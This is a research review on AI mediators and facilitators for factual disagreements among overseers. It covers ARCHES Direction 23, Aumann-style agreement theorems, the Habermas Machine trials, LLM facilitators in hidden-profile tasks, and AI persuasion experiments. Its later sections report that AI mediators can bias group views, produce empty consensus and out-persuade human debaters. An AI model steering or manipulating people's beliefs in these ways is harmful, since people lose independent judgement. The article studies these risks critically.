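# Using AI to moderate factual disagreements between people

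## The 2020 proposal and the theory of agreement

People who share responsibility for a decision often disagree about the facts behind it, such as whether a machine is faulty, how many patients a treatment would help, or whether a rumour is true. Chairpersons and mediators have long helped groups through such disputes, and researchers now study whether artificial intelligence (AI) can do part of that work. An AI mediator takes several people's views and drafts text meant to bring them closer together. An AI facilitator steers the discussion, for example by summarizing it or prompting quiet members, without supplying the answer.

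A belief disagreement is a disagreement about what is true. Two members of a hospital board have one if they expect different numbers of patients to benefit from a new scanner. If they agree on a number but still differ over whether the scanner matters more than a new ward, they disagree about values. Splitting the difference can be fair to both sides in a budget dispute, but between a right number and a wrong one it gives another wrong number. Using AI to moderate belief disagreements therefore raises the question of whether it brings people closer to the truth or only closer to each other.

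### Direction 23

Critch and Krueger (2020) proposed research on a service of this kind in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They examine how technical AI research could lower the risk of human extinction and describe 29 research directions, each with a motivating scenario and a discussion of possible harms. They sort the directions by the number of people and AI systems involved, and use the term "multi/single delegation" for cases where several people or institutions rely on one AI system. They expect such cases to become common because outsiders will want some control over any powerful system and its creators may disagree about how to use it.

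Direction 23, "moderating human belief disagreements", falls under that heading. The service would help people who oversee powerful systems, including AI systems, to resolve disputes about facts. Critch and Krueger compare it to the job of a workshop organizer. Some invitees will come only if the workshop takes place at a certain secluded venue. Others would enjoy the venue but wrongly believe that it is hard to reach by car. The organizer can correct them by mentioning in the advertisement that the airport is a 20-minute taxi ride away. In a harder case, the organizer doesn't know the answer but can suggest how to find it. One invitee complains that the date clashes with another conference, and a second says that it does not, so the organizer asks both to check with the people running that conference until the matter is settled.

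The report suggests that a moderation service could help overseers resolve a dispute and reach a correct collective judgement. It could also detect when a conflict of interest biases a committee member's view of a risk, then encourage that person to reflect or recommend that they stand aside. The most ambitious use involves two rival AI developers, each convinced that its own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. If a trusted third party could get them to agree in advance on who would probably win a race, they might merge their efforts and give the likely winner slightly more influence. This would be difficult because each side would gain from overstating its chances, and the theory behind the proposal assumes honest reports.

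Critch and Krueger warn that a service pushing too hard for agreement and too little for truth could produce groupthink, in which people bend their beliefs to fit the group's prevailing view. Elsewhere they note that bringing institutions together can reduce groupthink by exposing members to outside views, or increase it by leading them to see themselves as one large group. They also warn that research on how beliefs change could yield techniques for manipulating them, and they advise caution in sharing that research.

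Direction 24 covers disputes that moderation cannot resolve. It seeks a plan that everyone will carry out even though their beliefs or values still differ, much as a chief executive may find a course that addresses every director's concerns without changing any director's mind. Critch had already worked on the mathematics of such plans, which he discussed in a 2020 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. When two people with different beliefs build one AI agent to act for both, the agent can be Pareto optimal (no alternative would suit both of them better) only if it gives more weight over time to the person whose beliefs turn out to be more accurate. In effect, the two people are betting against each other. Critch stressed that he was describing such a deal, not recommending it. ARCHES also describes a drawback. If people can get things done without settling what is true, their beliefs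 may become less accurate because nobody has a reason to find out.

### When honest reasoners must agree

Critch and Krueger cite studies of deliberation among ordinary citizens and, at more length, a family of theorems as reasons to think Direction 23 is workable. Aumann proved the founding theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It states that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A prior is a person's probability before seeing private evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Both people must also update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

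The proof averages each person's probability for the event over all the situations that common knowledge leaves open. The first person's probability is the same number in every one of these situations, whatever that person has privately seen, so the average is that number too. The same goes for the second person. Both averages use the same prior over the same situations, so the two numbers must match. Knowing each other's figures is not enough to guarantee a match. Aumann gives a case with four equally likely states in which one person says 1/2, the other says 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They can differ without contradiction because one of them cannot be sure that their own figure is known to the other.

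For example, two overseers might each start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a system is faulty, then run independent tests that are each right 80% of the time. A faulty system is four times as likely as a sound one to produce a "faulty" result, so that result moves an overseer from even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. When the overseers then exchange probabilities, each can work out what the other's test showed and multiply the odds to combine the two results.

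| Test results | Each overseer alone | Average of the two opinions | After pooling the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "faulty", one "sound" | 80% and 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Both "faulty" | 80% and 80% | 80% | 94% (odds of 16 to 1) |
| Both "sound" | 20% and 20% | 20% | 6% |

Averaging gives the right figure only when the tests conflict, and then only because they are equally reliable. If the test that indicated a fault had been right 90% of the time, pooling the evidence would give 69%, while averaging the opinions would give 55%. A mediator who found two overseers both at 80% and recorded their consensus as 80% would be discarding evidence.

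The jump to 94% also depends on the tests being separate. Suppose there were two test runs and each overseer read the log of one, without knowing whether the other read the same log. Two reports of "faulty" then justify odds of only 6 to 1, or about 86%, which falls between the 80% justified if they read the same log and the 94% justified if they read different ones. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, works through a coin-flip version in which two opinions of 90% rise to about 94% when the two people swap opinions, then go to either 90% or 99% once they say what they saw. In 1976, Aumann raised the related difficulty that a person's stated probability does not show whether it is based on one observation or many, so two people may revise their probabilities several times before they agree.

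Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that the exchange ends after finitely many rounds if each person's information can take only finitely many forms. For any number n, they also built an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 rounds and then suddenly agree. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that two people with a common prior can come within ε of each other about a quantity between 0 and 1 by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) bits, where δ is the chance of failure they are willing to accept. Halving ε quadruples this bound. The bound does not depend on how much each person knows, which surprised Aaronson, who had expected that honest people still disagree because reaching agreement would take a very long conversation.

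The bound follows from a limit on how much error the exchange can remove. Each time a Bayesian revises a figure in response to the other's, the expected squared error falls by the expected square of the revision. While the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, each round removes at least δε² of error. The error starts no higher than 1 and cannot drop below zero, so the gap must close within about 1/(δε²) rounds. This limits the number of rounds but not the computation they require. Aaronson also gave a procedure that lets reasoners with limited computing power imitate ideal ones, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/ε⁶, which is a million for a gap of 0.1.

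Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* later dropped the requirement that priors be identical. It defined a "prior distance" δ (a different δ from Aaronson's), which is zero when a common prior exists. If two people's probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they can differ by at most δ. But δ describes the beliefs people hold now, by measuring how close together two priors could lie and still produce them. People who started with nearly the same priors can still end up far apart. For example, two engineers might both think an alarm has a one in a thousand chance of sounding, while one attributes 90% of alarms to real faults and the other attributes 90% to a bad sensor. Their priors differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point on any outcome, but once both hear the alarm, one puts the probability of a real fault at 90% and the other puts it at 10%.

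*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) drops the prior altogether. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model see different things about the same patients. Each day the two take turns stating a probability until they are close enough, and then they learn the outcome. Instead of perfect Bayesian reasoning, they need only "conversation calibration". For example, on the days when the doctor has just said 40% and the model replies 70%, the outcome should occur 70% of the time. The doctor has to meet the matching condition. If both do, then over a long enough run they agree within ε on all but a fraction δ of days, after at most 1/(δε²) rounds, which is Aaronson's rate. Their final predictions also have lower squared error than the first predictions of either. An ordinary model can be converted to meet the condition with a modest amount of computation.

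This version is the closest to something an engineer could build, and it looks promising for a hospital, but it fits the scenarios in ARCHES less well. Calibration is a property of a long series of forecasts with known outcomes, and two AI developers arguing over who would win a race have only one case. For a single case, Collina and colleagues recover the guarantee only by again assuming Bayesian reasoners with a shared and correct prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends the framework to many agents and many questions at once. It also drops the common prior, because nobody can expect an AI system to share one with every person on every task.

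### Agreement without truth

Aaronson wrote that whether the agreed figures match reality is "irrelevant" to the analysis. Honest Bayesians who swap estimates do not become less accurate on average, but their final estimates may reflect far less than all the information they hold between them.

Two people each see a fair coin that the other can't see, and someone asks them how likely the coins are to match. Whichever side each person sees, the chance is 50%, so both say 50%. Each knows the other's answer, and every condition of Aumann's theorem holds. They agree, but neither knows whether the coins match, although either could give the other the answer by saying which side they see. Psychologists study the same problem in the laboratory with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group can find the right answer only if its members share facts that each holds privately.

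Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, and Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, use this example in the form of two random bits. *Collaborative Prediction* traces the general point to the 1982 paper by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, who also called such cases "rare". Mathematically they are, because a slight bias in the coins removes the problem. If both coins land heads 51% of the time, a person who sees heads says 51% and a person who sees tails says 49%, so the figure reveals the coin. But this works only if people state probabilities to the percentage point and listeners can decode them. If someone rounds 51% to "about even", the problem returns, so the rarity of such cases is not very reassuring for human committees.

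Frongillo and colleagues found that agreement brings accuracy if the two people's evidence consists of substitutes, meaning that one piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. The two tests are substitutes. Starting from 50%, the first test lowers the expected squared error by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16, and the second lowers it by only about 0.04 more. The coins are complements, because seeing one doesn't reduce the error at all and seeing the second removes the entire 0.25. If the evidence has the substitutes property in every situation that the conversation might leave open, people who nearly agree are also nearly accurate.

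"Accurate" here means close to what the two people would believe if they pooled all their evidence, and that belief can still be false. If the system is sound, there is a 4% chance that both tests will wrongly report a fault, and the overseers will then agree that a fault is 94% likely.

The 2025 paper by Collina and colleagues weakens the condition. It requires only that whenever the pooled information could beat a constant guess, at least one person's own information could beat it too, even slightly. The coin example still fails this condition. Collina and colleagues also show that Bayesians who agree do at least as well as the best linear formula on their combined information, whatever the prior. This guarantee doesn't help with the coins, because the best linear formula there is to say 50% every time.

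*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the whole approach. It studies people who must choose an action together, and measures a problem's difficulty by the length of the shortest conversation that would lead to the best choice. The paper constructs problems in which the parties immediately agree on a bad choice. When ten bits of conversation would have been enough to reach the best choice, the one they agree on can earn no more than 1/32 out of a possible 1. Continuing until no further exchange would upset the agreement gives a better guarantee, but can take exponentially longer than reading out all the evidence. The paper instead offers an efficient method for designing short conversations around the decision, in which each party reports which of a few chosen categories its evidence falls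 into. The method works whenever some short and useful conversation exists, which is a weaker requirement than the earlier accuracy conditions. However, it needs a full description of the problem in advance, including probabilities, which overseers in a live dispute will rarely have. The result still gives moderators a reason to ask people what they have seen as well as what they think, as the workshop organizer did.

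An AI system in the conversation can itself produce empty agreement. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models people who judge a claim one after another, all seeing the same AI credibility rating. Once the rating is at least as reliable as a person's own evidence, everyone follows it, and their matching judgments contain no information beyond the rating. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and each of ten people would be right 75% of the time alone. An outsider who treats their ten matching verdicts as independent would put the odds that they are right at about 59,000 to 1, when the true odds are 4 to 1.

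### Why people fall short of the assumptions

Aumann doubted from the start that the theorem described real people. Economists had defended the common prior with John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann conceded that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". But they might also disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, or because they ignore information that they find unpleasant.

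Aaronson lists more reasons why real disagreements may not fit the theory: people defend opinions for fun, misreport what they think, distrust what others report, or read the same sentence differently. One example shows how far ordinary conversation is from the model. Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she would say 90%. In a normal conversation, Alice might hope to move Bob to 15%. If both were Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average.

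Critch was blunter in the interview with Filan than in ARCHES, calling Aumann's work an important starting point whose assumptions are "robustly wrong" about the real world. Critch said of the shortfall that "you can only get .3 when the theorem requires a 1". People differ in genes, culture and education before they meet, so they do not share a prior. They are also not Bayesians, because perfect updating would take infinite computation and because people change their minds just by thinking, without new evidence.

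Filan objected that common knowledge, at least, seems easy to achieve, since people often know that they disagree. Critch doubted this. For example, two people might argue about whether the public needs privacy from AI systems and, after much work, reduce the argument to whether people without that privacy will end up distressed. They now seem to disagree only about a prediction, but one of them may count a slightly faster pulse as distress and the other may not. In Critch's experience, talking longer about a stubborn disagreement always reveals some confusion or missing information of this sort, and both people turn out to have been wrong about what they disagreed on. Exchanging probabilities would not have exposed the problem, since each person was assigning a probability to a different question.

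## Experiments that measure agreement: the Habermas Machine

Researchers who test AI mediation on real people have mostly measured whether participants end up agreeing. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and tested on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

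### How the machine works

A group of about five people considers a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?" Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion, usually with reasons. The machine then produces a group statement, a short text meant to express what the members can jointly endorse. The members never talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues compare this to "caucus mediation", in which a mediator meets each party alone before making a proposal.

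The Habermas Machine uses two language models. The larger one drafts 16 candidate statements from all the members' written opinions. The smaller one predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's opinion, and a simulated election uses these predictions to pick a winner. The machine repeats this process to produce several statements, which the members then rank themselves. Each member writes a private critique of the top statement, the machine drafts revised statements in response, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the top initial statement and the top revised one. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

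The researchers trained the smaller model on earlier participants' rankings of statements, and the larger one on statements that participants had rated highly. Both models therefore learned what people approve of, but received no signal about whether a statement was true.

The simulated and real elections both use the Schulze method, which compares candidate statements two at a time and keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Suppose five members of a hospital board disagree about how many patients a new scanner would help each year. The figure is 900 in statement A, 500 in B and 100 in C.

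| Number of members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A > B > C |
| 2 | C > B > A |
| 1 | B > A > C |

B beats A by 3 to 2, because C's two supporters prefer B to A. It also beats C by 3 to 2, because A's two supporters prefer B to C. B therefore wins, although only one member put it first. If the true figure is 900, the board has endorsed a wrong number and can't detect the mistake from the count, because the ballots contain only preferences. When members rank figures by how close they are to their own estimates, the middle estimate wins. That can be a sensible guess if the members judged independently, but it doesn't help them find out who is right.

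Sometimes the rankings form a circle, and no statement beats all the others. If A's two supporters moved B to last place, C would beat B by 4 to 1, B would beat A by 3 to 2, and A would beat C by 3 to 2. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest victory. C beats B directly with four votes, while B can reach C only through A, with three votes at each step, so C finishes ahead of B. A and C tie for first place. A's supporters could therefore knock out B, the compromise, by pretending to dislike it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the machine assumes sincere input and that people who use it repeatedly may learn to manipulate the result. The rival AI developers in ARCHES would have a strong reason to manipulate it, since each gains by overstating their chances.

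### Preference and convergence

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the members' opinions.

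Revising the statements in response to participants' critiques made them more popular. In three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had put more effort into the revised statement, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which some of the later statements were written without using the critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used them.

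The researchers also tested whether people changed their minds. Before and after the session, participants rated how far they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". The index of group agreement is the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 60 points. The index rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one member joining the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

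In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and agreement did not change. Mediation may not require an AI, though. In an exploratory analysis of the rounds that human mediators won, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged to a similar degree, which suggests that the caucus procedure itself may account for much of the effect. This evidence is weak because participants in those rounds had also read a statement from the machine. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplementary materials, also puts the human mediators' effect on agreement at about the same level as the machine's. If that is right, the machine's main advantages are speed and cost. It drafts a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

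A mediator could also create agreement by favouring the majority. To test for this, the researchers used software that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Members of the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line explains only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions. People's views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

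Weighting opinions by headcount makes sense when people want different things. When they disagree about facts, one member who has read the test log should count for more than four who have not, and the Habermas Machine has no way to account for that.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people recruited to represent the UK population. They met in small groups for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

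When separate groups all shift in the same direction, they may have found the same good reasons, or the machine may have influenced them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups were more likely to move towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. The estimated effect was positive (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07) but not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with no effect and also with an effect about twice as large as the estimate. The test would also miss the influence of a statement that took a middle position but gave one side better arguments.

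### Agreement about policy and agreement about facts

Most of the questions in these experiments concerned policy, so participants could have disagreed about values, facts or both. A person who opposes voting at 16 may object on principle, or may believe that 16-year-olds would vote the way their parents do. The machine combines both kinds of reason in one statement, and the researchers measured only whether people supported the policy. They acknowledge that the machine can't check facts and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. The virtual assembly also left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include. The results are good evidence that the procedure brings people's views closer together, but nobody measured whether those views became more accurate.

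*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the resulting agreement "underdetermined" because participants' rankings don't show whether a group reasoned its way to common ground or was given a wording everyone could accept. For example, two engineers might both endorse "the alarm system needs attention" while one believes the machine is failing and the other blames the sensor.

Participants may also have trusted the statements for the wrong reasons. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this objection in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the research group MINT, they argue that people may see the machine as objective because they misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method and training. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes a similar point in *Computation and Deliberation*, an article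 in the computing magazine CACM. He warns that people may examine a statement less critically if they think its source is neutral, and calls for research into whether they judge identical statements differently when a machine appears to have written them. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving two groups the same text under different labels.

In 2026, Tessler and colleagues discussed trust in the machine without mentioning Cohen and Kugelberg's letter. They worried more about the opposite problem, that people would reject an algorithm's output even when it was good. They suggested explaining how the system works and letting participants see and correct its predictions of their votes. This would also partly answer Cohen and Kugelberg's objection, since someone who has seen the machine predict their ranking wrongly is less likely to treat its output as an objective finding. They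 also noted that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. That is less reassuring, because people who trust a source too much don't usually feel pressured by it.

Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine's design makes agreement a necessary outcome, so a group can't conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. The paper also objects that participants never exchange arguments, and that the design treats the final statement as settled when democratic decisions should stay open to challenge. It adds that Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable" and asked only that people be open to it. The criticism is based on what DeepMind has published, since the developers had not released the machine for public use.

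Tessler and colleagues had already answered part of this in 2024, when they wrote that a group statement need not express a single view and that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. In 2026 they added that the machine's statements are proposals for people to revise or reject, and could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". For belief disagreements, a statement like that could be more useful than a compromise, because the group would know what to investigate. But the machine's training doesn't specifically favor such statements. The point about missing arguments is harder to answer, because a member who doubts another's figure can say so in a critique but can't ask where the figure came from.

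The 2026 paper also proposes ways to bring in trustworthy information. Before a group meets, an AI system could help each person learn about the topic and test their assumptions, using web searches or a set of balanced sources that people had checked in advance. During the discussion, participants could write notes challenging each other's factual claims, an idea borrowed from Community Notes on the social network X. A vote like the one the Habermas Machine uses would then decide which notes the whole group sees. This would show people more facts but still select them by agreement.

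Tessler and colleagues warn that such help could turn into "cooking the books", meaning unfairly silencing minority views or taking control away from the participants. They add that one-on-one coaching also risks manipulation because it builds rapport. In a factual dispute, help is hard to distinguish from cooking the books, because correcting a minority's false belief also weakens its case. An assistant that briefed every member from the same flawed source would produce the groupthink that Critch and Krueger feared, and this would count as a success on the index of group agreement.

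### Newer models and other designs

Nobody appears to have repeated the human experiments with a current model. Tessler and colleagues built the machine on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. They also tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, with instructions but no special training, and it predicted people's rankings less accurately than the machine's small trained model. That comparison is now old too. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) comes closest to a rerun. It used the machine's method with the open model Gemma 2 9B and had language models score the statements. The score, where lower is better, was 15.54 with one candidate statement and 15.55 with 50, so adding candidates brought no clear improvement. Because no people ranked the statements, this doesn't show whether participants would still prefer the machine's text to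 a human mediator's.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a different role for AI, using a chatbot to prepare people individually for a group discussion. The 1,173 participants, all in the United States, were in 391 groups of three. Some spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed one of three policies by text chat: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance), federal funding for public broadcasting, or live facial recognition by police.

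Li and colleagues scored the discussions on a "discourse quality index", which gives higher scores for well-justified arguments, respect for opponents and attempts to find consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so about 62% of them scored above the typical video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the difference from the video groups was 0.38 standard deviations. Opinions within groups also converged most after the chatbot sessions, although people changed their views by about the same total amount in all three conditions.

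Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. People who had just talked to the chatbot may have picked up a style that the model scores highly, although the researchers did check its scores against another model's and against human judgements of 108 messages. The index also doesn't measure accuracy, so a false claim with a careful justification can score well. Still, asking people to separate what they know from what they assume is a natural first step in resolving a factual disagreement, and the experiment would be worth repeating on questions with known answers.

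In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) had AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent people. On their public website, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion, propose group statements and rank the proposals. The Schulze method then picks a winner. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.745 against 0.649 on a scale where 1 means identical). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site ever revised one. Agreement among such agents may partly reflect habits that the underlying models share, just as ten people who all follow one AI rating provide no more evidence than the rating itself. Low and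 colleagues also found a trade-off between statements that the agents recognized as their own and statements specific enough to act on. Vague statements are a particular problem in factual disputes, because people can't test them.

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested AI stand-ins for people on a problem with a right answer. In the Wason task, people decide which cards they must turn over to check whether a rule holds. Shao took 100 human groups that had discussed the task, gave each participant's starting answer to an AI agent, and ran the discussions again with the agents. In the closest comparisons, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus was unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

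## Experiments that measure accuracy and influence

Experimenters can check whether a group has moved closer to the truth only if they know the answer. In a hidden-profile task, they know it because they write the facts that the members have to pool.

Groups often fail to pool the facts their members hold, partly because facts known to fewer people are less likely to come up. If each person in a group of three has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know will come up 66% of the time, and a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time. Conversational habits make the problem worse. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, quiet members don't share what they know, and groups settle on an early favourite before hearing the remaining facts.

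### A facilitator that did not know the answer

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Each candidate had ten ratings. Everyone saw four of them, and each member privately saw two more. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. The table shows how many "exceptional" ratings each member could see before the discussion.

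| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All facts together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The groups discussed the candidates by text chat for at least five minutes and then voted individually. Members earned a bonus if all three chose A. A third of the groups had no help, a third had an AI facilitator that wrote to each member privately, and a third had one that wrote to the whole group.

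The facilitator, which ran on GPT-5, checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be: summarizing the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate by arguing for a rival candidate. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 drafted a short message of that kind. If somebody posted while it was drafting, the system discarded the draft and started again from the latest conversation.

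The facilitator had no access to the ratings that identified A as the best candidate. However, its instructions named the attributes that members held privately, and its summaries counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, which was how the experiment defined the right answer. A facilitator in a real dispute would seldom know who held the missing information or how to score it.

All three members chose A in 32.6% of the unaided groups and in 56.5% of the groups with either kind of facilitator. A gap this large is unlikely to arise by chance, but its true size is uncertain because each condition had only 46 groups. Unanimity of any kind also became more common. Córdova and colleagues published odds ratios instead of counts, but the ratios imply that 23 unaided groups, 37 groups with private messages and 38 groups with shared messages voted unanimously. Subtracting the groups that chose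 A leaves 8 of the 46 unaided groups and 23 of the 92 facilitated groups that agreed on a wrong candidate.

| Condition | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split vote | Unanimous votes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 | 8 | 23 | 65% |
| Private messages | 26 | 11 | 9 | 70% |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 | 12 | 8 | 68% |

This is the most direct check available for the groupthink that Critch and Krueger feared, and the result is mildly reassuring. Slightly more groups agreed on a wrong candidate when they had a facilitator, but the increase is small enough to be chance. The facilitator mainly made unanimous votes more common, and about two-thirds of those votes were correct with or without a facilitator.

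The study counted a 2 to 1 vote for A as a failure, so a facilitator could have raised the score just by persuading the last dissenter. Half of the unaided groups split. If many of those groups had a majority for A, an organization that decides by majority vote would gain less than the rise from 32.6% to 56.5% suggests.

To find where the extra correct votes came from, Córdova and colleagues used the transcripts to work out whether the facts available to each member by the end of the discussion pointed to A. Among groups where at most one member had good grounds for choosing A, 6 of 28 unaided groups still chose it unanimously, compared with 15 of 33 that received private messages. Those groups account for nine of the eleven extra successes in the private condition. Their members may have sensibly trusted a better-informed colleague, or they may have been lucky. Shared messages worked more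 as the theory describes. Groups that received them disclosed more private facts about A (2.3 on average, against 1.7 without help), and seven of their eleven extra successes came from groups where at least two members had good grounds for choosing A.

### More facts but no better decisions

An earlier and larger experiment found no improvement in decisions. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each city's score was its number of favourable facts minus its number of unfavourable ones. The best city scored 6, the runner-up 2 and the third 0. The researchers divided the facts so that each member's share made the runner-up look best.

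Some groups had a facilitator running on GPT-4o, an older model, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups. In 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of unaided groups. But only 23% of the AI-facilitated groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups, 30% of groups with a human facilitator and 21% of groups that saw a single message asking them to share what they knew. These differences could be due to chance.

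If the AI-facilitated groups had added up the facts they mentioned, 63% of them would have chosen the best city. Instead, they seem to have given more weight to facts about the runner-up. A one-point change in the runner-up's score had an 86% stronger association with the group's choice than a one-point change in the best city's score.

The members' starting positions probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. In the hiring task, each member began with a different favourite, and one of them was right, so the disagreement was obvious and somebody was ready to argue for A. In the city task, all five members began with the same wrong favourite, so nobody had much reason to question it. This matters for Direction 23 because people call in a moderator when they disagree, and a group that already agrees on something false is less likely to ask for one.

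Other differences may have contributed. The GPT-5 facilitator decided when to speak and could argue against an emerging consensus, while the GPT-4o facilitator mostly spoke on a schedule and was instructed only to encourage people to contribute and keep score. The hiring task had a simple rule for finding the best candidate, but members of the city groups had to judge how much each fact mattered. Alsobay and colleagues also scored majority decisions, so persuading a last dissenter could not improve a group's result. An experiment that gave the newer facilitator to groups with a shared false belief would help separate these explanations.

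Both experiments differ greatly from a dispute between overseers. The participants were strangers who met once in a text chat, and they had no conflicting interests. One of the rival AI developers in ARCHES might withhold or invent facts to serve its own interests, and a facilitator that relies on what people type would include the invented facts in its summary. Neither experiment compared the AI with a trained human facilitator. Alsobay and colleagues used ordinary participants as facilitators, and Córdova and colleagues had no human facilitators. The hiring experiment also lost 48 groups, mostly because somebody never cast a final vote.

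### Persuasion in one-to-one conversations

An AI system that helps a group talk can also influence what the group decides. The best evidence on how much AI can change people's views comes from conversations with one person at a time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. Because the positions concerned policy, a change in rating could reflect new beliefs about the facts, new values or both.

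The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat. The AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

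The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

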